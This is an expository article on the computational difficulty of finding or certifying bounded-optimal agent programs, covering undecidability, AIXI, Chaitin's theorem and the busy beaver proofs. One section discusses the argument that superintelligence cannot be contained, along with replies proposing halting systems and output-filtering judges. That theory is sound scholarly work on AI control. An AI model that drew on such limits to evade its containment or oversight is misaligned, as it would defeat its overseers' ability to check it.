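# The computational difficulty of finding or certifying a bounded-optimal agent program

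## What a bounded-optimal program is, and what finding and certifying one mean

A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its hardware can run. "Best" takes thinking time into account. Under a chess clock, a program that finds a superb move after its time has run out scores worse than one that plays a decent move early. Researchers in artificial intelligence proposed the idea as a replacement for perfect rationality, the standard under which an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much calculation that requires. No physical machine meets that standard except in trivial settings, but every finite machine has a best program for a given job. Whether anyone can find that program, or prove that a candidate is best, is a separate question for the theory of computation.

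The idea was circulating by the mid-1980s, and Russell and Subramanian (1995) defined it formally in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

### The definition

An agent receives percepts and produces actions. An agent function f assigns an action to every possible percept history. It is an abstract table that doesn't specify how the agent computes its actions, and some entries may be the null action, for times when the agent is still computing.

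Inside the agent there is an agent program l, running on a machine M (Russell and Subramanian say "architecture"). The machine is a fixed interpreter. At each time step it takes the program, the program's internal state and the current percept, and returns a new internal state and an action:

M : L_M × I × O → I × A

L_M is the set of all programs the machine can run, and I, O and A are the sets of internal states, percepts and actions. The machine executes only finitely many instructions per step. A program that needs thirty seconds to choose a move therefore emits null actions during that time, and the move is based on a percept that is thirty seconds old.

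Running a program l on a machine M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). Feasible(M) is the set of all agent functions that programs can produce on M. This set is far smaller than the set of computable functions, because a function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, but feasible on M only if some program running on M returns that output at the right moment.

The environment E consists of a starting state, a rule for how the agent's action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives. An agent function and an environment together fix a whole history of states, effects(f, E), and a utility function U scores that history. The designer supplies U; nothing requires the agent to represent it internally. The value of a program is then

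V(l, M, E) = U(effects(Agent(l, M), E))

and if the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V becomes the average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. From here on E can stand for either case. A bounded-optimal program is one that maximises this value over the programs the machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

Perfect rationality maximises the same V over all agent functions, feasible or not. Formally, it differs from bounded optimality only in the set being searched.

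### Chess on an eight-megabyte computer

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with chess, played under tournament rules against human grandmasters on an ordinary personal computer. The perfectly rational agent function always makes the move that maximises its expected points, and they claim that no program can play this way. A programmer can easily write a search that follows every line of play to the end of the game and picks the optimal move, but the agent function this program produces is poor, because the program runs out of time while still calculating and loses the game. They call this property calculative rationality, meaning that the program eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started, perhaps 10^50 times too late.

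Now suppose the computer has 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 (67,108,864) bits, so the memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. If a computer had tested a trillion programs a second since the Big Bang, the number tested so far would have 30 digits. Only a small fraction of the possible programs play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score under tournament conditions.

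A best program exists because a finite collection of numbers has a largest member. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) presents this as the attraction of the idea, a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution". He describes the solution as one program or a small class of equivalent ones. "Small" may be optimistic, since any program that leaves a single byte of memory unused has 256 versions that behave identically, but ties don't affect the definition. The existence argument doesn't identify the best program. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce the identity" of that program, and nobody has announced it since. They moved on to machines simple enough to solve, such as a mail sorter, and to a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows for a constant factor in the speed of the machine.

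### Why the definition ranks programs and not deliberations

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality from what he called type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian, who allow that other readings are possible, take this to mean that for each decision the agent picks the best combination of a sequence of computations and the action it leads to. In chess, such an agent would examine exactly those positions that lead it to the best move obtainable before the time limit.

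Choosing the ideal sequence of computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. If the agent must also limit the computation it uses to make that choice, it faces a further decision about how to decide, and so on. The philosopher David Thorstad treats this regress of higher-order decision problems as one of the two paradoxes of bounded rationality.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress by ranking whole programs. A bounded-optimal program may reason about its own reasoning, but only as far as doing so raises V. Deciding whether to think longer about a move takes clock time, like any other use of the processor. The two standards coincide when the designer is preparing an agent for a single decision in a single situation, but they diverge once one program has to handle many situations.

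The definition moves the optimising from the agent to the designer, and V does not count the time the designer spends on it.

### Evaluating, finding, certifying

The designer may face any of three tasks, and results about one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

Evaluation means computing V(l, M, E) for one given program, or at least deciding whether it reaches a threshold θ. With a single deterministic environment and a finite span of time, the designer can run the program and observe its value. When there are many possible environments, the value is an average over them, and the number of cases can be extremely large.

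Program search means finding a program of highest value. Its yes-or-no version is to decide whether any program l in L_M has V(l, M, E) ≥ θ.

Certifying a candidate program l means proving that V(l′, M, E) ≤ V(l, M, E) for every other program l′ in L_M. A certificate is evidence that lets a checker confirm this without repeating the search.

On a toy machine with three bits of memory, finding and certifying an optimal program are both trivial. There are eight programs, so the designer can evaluate each and keep the best, and the list of eight values is the certificate. With n bits the list has 2^n entries, and finding and certifying begin to differ. A designer can show that a good program exists by presenting it for evaluation, or that a program l is not optimal by presenting a better one. But the claim that l is optimal concerns every program, and there is no obvious object to present as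 proof, so a designer could find the best chess program by luck and never know it.

If a program achieves a score that no program could exceed, such as by winning every game, evaluating it is enough to certify it. Otherwise, the proof must also show that none of the programs that haven't been evaluated would do better.

### Two meanings of "harder"

Finding a bounded-optimal program and executing it are separate computations, and asking whether finding the program is harder than solving the agent's problem confuses the two. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) distinguish them in *Computational Rationality*, which uses bounded optimality to explain human behaviour. They set out each explanation as an "optimal program problem", defined by a machine, an environment and a utility function. They point out that the scientist doing the analysis has to find the optimal program, while the agent has to execute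 it.

Running the program takes time at every decision, and V already accounts for this because a slow program acts late. Finding the program takes work only once, at the design stage. Either can be slow while the other is quick. The exhaustive chess search takes an afternoon to write, but it would need longer than any tournament lasts to choose a move. A table listing the right reply to every position in noughts and crosses takes some work to compile, but each move is then a lookup. So a theorem that program search is very hard does not show that the resulting agent will be slow, and an agent's speed is no evidence that it was easy to design.

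Comparing the two problems also requires specifying their inputs. In the original decision problem for chess, the input is a position and the output is a move. In program search, the input is a description of a machine and an environment, and the output is a program. For a single computer and environment, the answer is a fixed string of bits, which a trivial program could print if anyone knew which bits to include. Theorems about difficulty therefore concern families of problems, such as machines with n bits of memory for every n, or all environments that can be described in some language.

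### The vocabulary of computational difficulty

An algorithm for a problem is a procedure that stops with a correct output on every allowed input. Its worst-case running time T*(n) is the longest it takes on any input of size n. The algorithm has complexity O(f(n)) if there are constants k and n₀ such that T*(n) ≤ k·f(n) whenever n > n₀, so constant factors and small inputs don't matter.

Sorting shows that it is possible to prove a limit on every algorithm of a certain kind, including those nobody has written. N items can stand in N! orders. Comparing two items has two outcomes, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible. Four items have 24 orders, and four comparisons can distinguish only 16, so every method based on comparisons needs a fifth in some cases. Course notes from the University of Washington derive the general result that any such method takes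 time at least proportional to N log N in the worst case. The notes also cover counting sorts, which can be faster because they do not compare items. A certificate of bounded optimality has to cover every program in L_M, so a lower bound that applies to only one kind of program is not enough.

No algorithm can solve some problems. One is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. For example, a program that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number never stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program as input, loops forever if that program halts when given its own text, and stops if it doesn't. When given its own text, D would then halt exactly if it did not halt, which is a contradiction,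 so no such algorithm exists.

A reduction extends such a result from one problem to another. For example, we can take any program, remove its print instructions, and make it print "done" just before it stops. The altered program prints "done" exactly when the original halts. An algorithm that could determine which programs print "done" would solve the halting problem, so none exists.

If an algorithm can solve a problem, complexity theorists classify the problem by the resources needed to solve it. "Polynomial" below means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The examples all use the formula "x and (y or z)", whose three variables can each be true or false, giving eight combinations.

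| Class | Which yes-or-no questions belong to it | A typical question | For "x and (y or z)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers in polynomial time | Is the formula true when x and z are true and y is false? | Yes |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate, checkable in polynomial time | Does some combination make it true? | Yes |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a certificate | Do all combinations make it true? | No: x false refutes it |
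| PP | A polynomial-time procedure with coin flips accepts more than half the time exactly when the answer is "yes" | Do more than half of the combinations make it true? | No: 3 of 8 |
| NP^PP | As NP, but the checker gets answers to PP questions for free | Can one fix x so that more than half of the combinations of y and z make it true? | Yes: with x true, 3 of 4 |
| PSPACE | An algorithm answers using polynomial memory, for as long as it likes | If one player sets x, an opponent sets y, and the player then sets z, can the player force it to be true? | Yes |

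NP and coNP both contain P, PP contains NP and coNP, NP^PP contains PP, and PSPACE contains NP^PP. Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most researchers expect it does not. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in it reduces to that problem in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class. These classes describe worst-case difficulty, so a complete problem can have many easy instances.

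Most of these classes arise in planning under uncertainty. A plan is a simple agent program, such as a fixed sequence of actions whose effects depend partly on chance. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) finds that, for compactly described domains, testing and finding small plans is complete for NP, coNP, PP, NP^PP, coNP^PP or PSPACE, depending on the version of the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* gives the general pattern that if evaluating a plan is complete for a class C, then deciding whether a good plan exists is typically complete for NP^C.

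The NP^PP row of the table has this form, with x as the plan and y and z as chance events. Evaluating a plan means counting the chance outcomes that favour it, which is a PP problem, and finding a plan also requires searching over plans. Without chance, evaluating a fixed sequence of actions drops to P and finding one drops to NP.

Certifying that a plan is optimal means ruling out a better one. Where finding a plan that reaches a given threshold is NP^PP-complete, ruling one out is coNP^PP-complete, because "no plan reaches the threshold" is the negation of "some plan does". However, these theorems don't count the time spent computing what to do, which affects how well an agent program performs.

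## Undecidability: why no general test can confirm that a program is optimal

The planning problems above are hard, but an algorithm with enough time can solve all of them. If agent programs have no limits on memory or running time, however, no algorithm can correctly determine for every agent program whether it is optimal.

### Rice's theorem

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation seems to rule out a general test for optimality. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of computable partial functions, no algorithm can take the text of any program and decide whether the function that the program computes has the property. A partial function may have no value for some inputs, and a program that computes it runs forever on those inputs. A property is non-trivial if some computable partial functions have it and others don't.

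*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces the theorem with a simple property, whether a program computes n + 1. Suppose an algorithm could decide this for every program. For any program P and input i, we can write a new program T that takes a number n, runs P on i, discards the result, and then returns n + 1. If P halts on i, T computes n + 1. If P runs forever, T returns nothing. The algorithm only reads T's text, so we could get its answer without running T. That answer would reveal whether P halts on i, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

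The proof works for any other non-trivial property. A program that loops on every input computes the empty function, which has no values. If the empty function lacks the property, we replace "return n + 1" with a program whose function has it. If the empty function has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since a test for one is also a test for the other.

The property has to belong to the function a program computes, not to the program's text. Whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, an example from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), is a property of the text, and anyone can settle it by counting.

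### Why the theorem does not cover agents directly

The proof of Rice's theorem relies on T being able to hang, and an agent program on Russell and Subramanian's clocked machine can't hang in that sense. The program emits an action at every step, even if only a null one, so its agent function is total, meaning that it has a value for every percept history. Optimality otherwise seems to be the kind of property the theorem covers, because it depends on what an agent does and some agents have it while others don't.

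Some non-trivial properties of total functions are easy to decide. For example, whether an agent ever presses the left button at its first step depends only on its behaviour, and the answer differs between agents. A designer can find the answer by running the agent for one step on each possible percept. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply to agent functions, because it would rule out such a test.

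Computability theorists have studied the same gap in the simpler setting of primitive recursive functions. Programs can compute these functions using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, so the programs always stop. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that Rice's theorem is false for these functions. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) works out which of their properties an algorithm can decide. So the undecidability of optimality for agents needs its own argument.

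### An agent that plays well until a program halts

In one example, a lamp shows red or green each second, and an agent has a red button and a green button. Pressing the matching button in second t earns 2^−t points, so the first second is worth a half, the next a quarter, and so on forever. An agent that always matches the lamp earns 1 point in total, the maximum possible.

Now take any program P that needs no input, and build an agent A from it. Each second, A presses the matching button and also executes one more instruction of P in the background. If P ever halts, A presses the wrong button from the next second onwards. If P halts in second k, A's total is

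V(A) = 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^−k = 1 − 2^−k

and if P never halts, the total is exactly 1. So A is optimal exactly when P never halts. An algorithm that could recognise optimal agents in the lamp game would solve the halting problem, and therefore none exists.

The argument carries over to any environment if a few conditions hold. The designer must already have an optimal agent for A to copy. The machine must have enough spare time at each step to run an instruction of P without delaying the agent's own action. Its memory must be unlimited, because P may keep needing more. The agent must also run forever, in an environment where mistakes reduce its utility however late they come. The need for spare time limits where the argument applies. If the best chess program needs every cycle of its processor, a copy that also simulates P will play worse even if P never halts.

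This difficulty arises because an agent program can contain an arbitrary computation and make its behavior depend on the result. None of it comes from the agent's task, which is simple.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, use a more adversarial construction that also works here. Suppose someone offers a test for optimality that always finishes. A designer can write an agent that matches the lamp while running the test on its own code in the background. If the test returns "optimal", the agent starts pressing the wrong button, and if it returns "not optimal", the agent keeps matching the lamp. The verdict is wrong either way, so for any proposed test, a designer can write an agent that the test misjudges.

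Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, applies a similar trick to running times. From any program H, Gajser builds a new program that, on an input of length n, simulates H for n + 1 steps. If H halts in that time, the new program loops forever; otherwise it stops. The new program therefore runs within n + 1 steps on every input exactly when H never halts. This argument needs inputs of unlimited length, just as the lamp game needs unlimited running time. So the difficulty can arise even for a program that is supposed to finish each job quickly, if the jobs can be of any size.

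### A better rival can be shown, but its absence cannot be confirmed

In the lamp game, a designer who watches a faulty agent for long enough will eventually see it press the wrong button, but no finite amount of watching can confirm that an agent is perfect.

The same asymmetry holds wherever the value of a program is computable, which means that an algorithm can calculate V(l, M, E) to any accuracy the designer asks for. Discounting usually makes this possible. If later rewards count for less and less, a long enough finite run fixes the total to within any chosen margin. (Without discounting, rewards in the distant future might reverse any lead, so even a comparison of two programs may never come to an end.)

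To look for a program better than l, the designer lists all programs in some order. At stage n, the designer calculates the values of l and of the first n programs on the list to within 2^−n. The search stops when another program's calculated value exceeds l's by more than the two errors combined, for example 0.75 against 0.70 with an error of at most 0.01 in each. That program and the calculation together form a certificate that l is not optimal. The search eventually finds a better program if one exists, and otherwise it never ends.

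Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, state that for any computable quantities f and g, the claim "f is greater than g" is semi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm can confirm it whenever it is true. An algorithm can therefore refute the claim "f is no greater than g" whenever it is false, but there may be no algorithm that can confirm it whenever it is true.

Every sound method of certifying optimality must miss some optimal agents. Suppose a procedure eventually confirmed every optimal agent and never confirmed any other. The designer could run it alongside the search for rivals. One of the two would always stop, so together they would decide whether a given agent is optimal, which the lamp game shows is impossible.

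### Shortest programs, fastest programs and growth rates

Compiler writers jokingly call a version of this result the full employment theorem. A size-optimising compiler takes a program and returns a shorter one that behaves identically, and a perfect one would always return the shortest. If a program takes no input, prints nothing and never halts, its shortest equivalent is a one-instruction endless loop. If such a program does halt, its shortest equivalent is one that stops at once. A perfect compiler's output would therefore show whether the original program halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program, so no perfect size-optimising compiler exists.

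It follows that every correct compiler can be improved. For any such compiler, there is some program that it fails to shorten fully. A programmer can improve the compiler by adding a special case that returns the shortest version of that program. Finding such a program may be hard, but one always exists, even for the improved compiler.

A different difficulty is that some tasks have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967 with his speedup theorem. He showed that for any chosen speedup, given as a computable function of the running time, there is a computable yes-or-no function for which every program has a rival at least that much faster on all but finitely many inputs. If the chosen speedup is exponential, a program that takes 2^t steps on some large input has a rival that takes at most t steps, that rival has a still faster one, and so on without end.

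This matters for bounded optimality because Russell and Subramanian's existence argument needs a finite collection of programs. Any chain of improvements must stop on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, but it may go on forever if program memory is unlimited. A designer rewarded for speed on one of Blum's functions could always switch to a faster program and use a table of stored answers for the few inputs on which that program is slower. The functions in Blum's proof are artificial, though in one topological sense almost all computable yes-or-no functions have the same property. Particular tasks can still have a best method, and the lower bound of N log N comparisons shows that comparison sorting has one up to a constant factor. Marcus Hutter's universal search method gets around the theorem because Hutter compares it only with programs whose correctness and speed can be proved.

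A designer may therefore settle for a looser standard, such as asymptotic bounded optimality, which considers only how a program's running time grows. But this growth can be even harder to test than exact optimality in the lamp game. A program runs in polynomial time if, for some k, it stops within n^k + k steps on every input of length n. Watching the program can't confirm this, since there are always more inputs to try. It can't refute it either, because however long a run has taken, a larger k could still allow it.

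Logicians call this pattern, "there is a k such that for all inputs", Σ₂, and the simpler pattern of the halting problem, "there is a step at which P halts", Σ₁. Petr Hájek studied the polynomial-time programs in *Arithmetical Hierarchy and Complexity of Computation* (1979). Spector (2011), in *Polynomial Turing machines*, quotes Hájek's remark that the set of programs running in linear time is Σ₂-complete, as is the set running in quadratic time. Recognising the programs in either set is therefore as hard as any Σ₂ problem. Because Σ₂ is one level above Σ₁, even a device that answered every halting question correctly would not be enough to decide membership in every case.

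Restricting the machine can make a test possible. Gajser notes that a designer can check whether a program always stops within five steps by trying every input of length up to five, because the program has no time to read further. For single-tape Turing machines, Gajser gives an algorithm that can verify any reasonable time limit that grows more slowly than n log n. No such algorithm exists for limits of n log n and above.

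### How uncomputable is a perfect agent?

AIXI is an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. It isn't told in advance which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a program can describe or approximate from below, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total discounted reward. Because its computation is unlimited, AIXI solves the original decision problem in its most general form. Its place in the hierarchy of uncomputable problems therefore measures the difficulty of that problem, not of program search.

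Leike and Hutter show by contradiction that no algorithm can compute AIXI. If one could, a program could simulate AIXI and serve as an environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. In this environment, AIXI would learn to predict that its own policy earns no reward. Because AIXI gives the environment a fixed positive weight, the expected reward for deviating would stay above a fixed amount, while the expected reward for continuing would eventually fall below that amount. AIXI would then have to choose an action different from the one it chooses.

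The levels of the hierarchy measure how far a problem lies beyond ordinary computation. Δ₁ contains the problems that an algorithm can decide. Δ₂ contains those that an algorithm could decide with help from an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any halting question. An ordinary program can also approach a Δ₂ problem by producing a guess and revising it. The guess eventually becomes correct and stays so, but the program never signals that this has happened. Δ₃ needs a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that have the first oracle, and Δ₄ needs one stronger still. Leike and Hutter establish these upper limits:

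| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends, computable discounting | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI with an endless life, original definition | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with an endless life, revised definition | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

The original definition puts AIXI higher in the arithmetical hierarchy because it counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action yields a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other yields a tiny reward followed by an endless future without rewards. The agent chooses the tiny reward. Their revised definition counts all rewards and also places AIXI lower in the hierarchy.

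Accepting a value within ε of the best lowers the level in every row, because exact optimality requires the agent to deal with ties. An algorithm can choose between two actions by calculating their values more and more accurately until one is clearly higher, but it never stops if the values are equal. With a tolerance of ε, the algorithm can stop once the remaining error is small enough and take whichever action looks better.

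For a designer with a computable environment, this makes undecidability much less of a problem. In the lamp game, ten seconds of perfect play guarantee a total within 1/1,024 of the maximum, whatever P does later. The faults that a long test misses are those that reduce the total least. However, a finite calculation may still be very large. If rewards lose only 1% of their weight each second, an accuracy of one part in a thousand requires looking 688 seconds ahead. An exhaustive search through two buttons and two lamp colours over that time has 4^688 branches, a number with 415 digits.

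### One test for all programs, or a proof about one

We can still prove that a particular agent in the lamp game is optimal. For example, if P is the earlier program that counts up in search of a negative number, the agent built from it is optimal, and the proof takes one line. Undecidability means that no single method gives the right answer for every P.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may solve the halting problem correctly for some programs, but every algorithm fails on infinitely many. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the correct answers for those programs, and the patched algorithm would solve the halting problem. But we can't infer from this result how often the failures occur among programs that people actually write.

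Real computers also have finite memory, so the halting construction fails on them. A program with b bits of memory, running without outside input, has at most 2^b different states. If it hasn't halted after 2^b steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. With 20 bits of memory, a designer can find out whether the program halts in about a million steps. With 2^26 bits, the memory of the chess computer above, the limit is 2^(2^26) steps, so the test is possible in principle but would take far too long to run. Finite versions of Rice's theorem address how far a cleverer method could reduce the number of steps.

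Gumbau Mezquita argues that finiteness avoids undecidability only when the system is fixed. The argument rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. The proof turns any program P into a statement describing a complete run of P, laid out on a grid of time steps and memory cells. Some finite grid satisfies the statement exactly when P halts. A designer can check every case for a grid of one given size, but no general method can confirm that grids of all finite sizes fail to satisfy the statement. The result matters for a single guarantee meant to cover a system that may keep acquiring memory without a known limit. For a computer whose memory is fixed at 8 megabytes, the obstacle is still the amount of computation required.

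### Alfonseca and colleagues, and a reply

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the same kind of argument to claim that people can't fully control advanced AI. They ask whether an algorithm could decide if running a given program on a given input will harm humans. They build a program that first runs an arbitrary program T and then carries out an explicit harmful operation. This program does harm exactly when T halts, so the question is undecidable. A containment system that must let every harmless program run and stop every harmful one would need to answer it, so they conclude that such a system is impossible.

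Roman Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about controlling AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues try to bring it closer to a single machine by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its language includes the harmful operation. If one fixed machine executes whatever program it receives, including the harmful operation, no algorithm can decide for every input whether it is dangerous. But a machine that can simulate every program need not act on the results. An interpreter that runs any code but only ever displays a number is just as universal, and its actions are easy to predict. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter for all programs, but leaves open whether someone could build a particular capable system and prove it safe.

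Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability but argue that developers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. They propose starting with a finite set of components proven to have the desired property, and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This yields an infinite family of systems, all proven to have it. They also want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. An agent that calls a network in a loop may not, so they add a counter that forces it to stop. For a network with an input of L bits, a checker could then try all 2^L inputs, which makes the property decidable but usually impractical to check.

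They also suggest a less demanding approach, which is to filter the system's outputs. A judge function examines each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a default that is known to pass. This design guarantees the property if someone can write the judge function, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty. They also note that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted classes of programs as too limited for a superintelligence facing problems such as epidemics and climate change. Computability theory doesn't settle that objection, because it is about usefulness.

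Optimality fits this scheme less well than safety. A judge can reject a forbidden action by checking that action alone, but a program is optimal only if no other program would have done better. A default action that passes a safety check may score badly, and running the judge takes time that the agent could have used to choose its action. Combining optimal parts doesn't reliably give an optimal whole either. The best one-hour program for openings and the best one-hour program for endgames don't make the best chess player if they must share one hour.

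## Limits on proving that one particular program is the best

Some agents in the lamp game can be proved optimal in one line, but for any set of axioms chosen in advance, some other optimal programs have no proof of optimality from those axioms.

Logicians define "proof" precisely using a formal system, a set of axioms and rules strict enough that a computer can check any proof written in it. A computer can therefore list all the system's theorems by generating every string of symbols in turn and recording what each valid proof proves. The usual system is ZF, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory, which is enough for almost all ordinary mathematics. The arguments below assume that the system is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true.

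### Only finitely many programs are provably shortest

Gregory Chaitin discovered this kind of limit in the early 1970s for the simplest form of optimality, program length. In any fixed programming language, with no limit on running time, every string has a shortest program that prints it, so infinitely many programs are the shortest for their output. Chaitin's theorem implies that a formal system can prove only finitely many of them to be shortest.

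The proof uses a program B that, for a chosen number N, lists the system's theorems until it reaches one of the form "K(s) > N" for a particular string s. B then prints s and stops. B consists of a fixed part, which lists and recognises theorems, and the number N. Suppose the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and N is 20,000, which takes 15 bits to write. B is then 10,015 bits long. If the system proved "K(s) > 20,000" for any string s, B would find such a theorem and print its string. The theorem would then be false, because a program of only 10,015 bits would have printed that string. A sound system therefore proves no such theorem.

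Certifying that a program of length L is the shortest for its output s means proving that K(s) > L − 1. For any program longer than 20,000 bits, this would imply K(s) > 20,000, which the system cannot prove. The system can therefore certify only finitely many programs as shortest, because only finitely many are 20,000 bits or shorter. Adding axioms can raise the threshold, but the enlarged system has a threshold too.

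A deadline removes the obstacle. If the program must print s within a minute, a designer can run every shorter program for a minute. If none prints s, the record of those runs proves that no shorter program meets the deadline.

### Running times that set theory cannot settle

Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft extended unprovability to running times in 1976. One of their results is an explicit algorithm whose running time is independent of the axioms of set theory, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute some claim about that running time. In a simple version, the algorithm takes an input of length n and spends n² steps checking ZF proofs, in a fixed order, for a proof that 0 = 1. It stops if it finds none and continues for another 2^n steps if it finds one.

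If ZF is consistent, the algorithm always stops after n² steps. ZF then cannot prove this, because the proof would also show that ZF contains no proof of 0 = 1, and by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. ZF also cannot prove the weaker claim that the algorithm takes fewer than 2^n steps on all large inputs. That claim would also imply that ZF is consistent, because if the algorithm found a contradiction at one input length, it would find the same one at every greater length.

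Hartmanis and Hopcroft applied a similar idea to the P versus NP question. They described an oracle, computable by an ordinary program, and showed that set theory can't settle whether P equals NP for machines that consult it.

These examples are artificial. In the first, a designer can delete the search for contradictions, and the remaining algorithm provably does the same job in n² steps. But a claim that a program is optimal must hold against every rival program, including those no sensible designer would write.

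### The busy beaver contest

The busy beaver contest, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how much work it can take to rule out every rival. The contestants are Turing machines, which work on an endless tape of cells that all start at 0. At each step, a machine reads the symbol in its current cell and finds the table entry for that symbol and its current state. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the entry is blank, the machine halts.

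S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine runs before halting. In the terms used for agents, a machine's transition table is the program, and its value is the number of steps it runs, or zero if it never halts. A best program exists because the number of tables is finite. However, no algorithm computes S(n) for every n. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because any n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never halt.

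Mathematicians have nevertheless proved some individual values, including S(1) = 1, S(2) = 6 and S(3) = 21. Allen Brady proved in 1983 that S(4) = 107. He had no formal argument for the last undecided machines, but he studied long printouts of their behaviour and was satisfied that they would never stop.

Among five-state machines, finding the best one was far easier than proving that it was the best. A two-day competition in Dortmund in 1983 produced a machine that ran for 134,467 steps. In 1989, after a computer search of about ten days, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran for 47,176,870. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this machine was the best, and no proof came until 2024.

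### Certifying the five-state champion

An online collaboration called bbchallenge, most of whose members had no academic post, produced the proof in spring 2024. A contributor known as mxdys assembled it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works.

A five-state table has ten entries, each of which is blank or holds one of 20 instructions, so there are 21^10 possible tables, about 16.7 trillion. Many differ only in entries that the machine never uses, or in the names of the states. The proof avoids these duplicates by starting with an empty table and running the machine until it reaches a blank entry. It then creates a new machine for each useful way of filling that entry and repeats the process on each. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

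Simulation is enough for the machines that halt, since none of them runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. A configuration is the tape's contents together with the machine's position and state. The main method for proving that a machine never halts is to find a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and is such that one step from any member leads to another member. The machine can never leave this set, so it never halts. The set may contain many configurations that the machine never reaches, which helps because a larger set is often simpler to describe.

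| Method | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Short simulation, stopping when the machine halts or starts repeating itself | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets defined by the short patterns that can appear on the tape | 6,005,142 |
| Closed sets defined by repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 |
| Closed sets found in advance and written into the proof | 40 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Conversion to a machine already decided | 24 |
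| Individual proofs | 13 |

Coq checks the 40 sets found in advance without repeating the search that produced them, so they are certificates in the strict sense. None of the general methods worked on the 13 machines with individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The whole check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms. The result now has a second formal version in Lean, another proof checker. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter on busy beaver research, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI system Claude to translate all but two of the machines' proofs, and the translation was complete by 25 July.

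### Why six states is harder

About 33 billion six-state machines remain after duplicates are removed, and the main difficulty is that some of those that halt run for too long to simulate. The current champion, which BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* credits to mxdys in June 2025, takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, so even evaluating it requires a mathematical argument. A tower of powers, 2^2^2^…, containing 65,536 twos gives the height of a second tower of twos, and the value of that second tower is 2↑↑↑5.

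Other six-state machines raise open problems in number theory. One, called Antihydra, in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly replaces an even number x with 3x/2 and an odd x with (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. The machine halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up like the results of fair coin flips, the machine almost certainly never halts. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that it does at about 10^−224,394,395. But they expect a proof to be very hard, because the rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody can certify a six-state champion without proving whether Antihydra halts.

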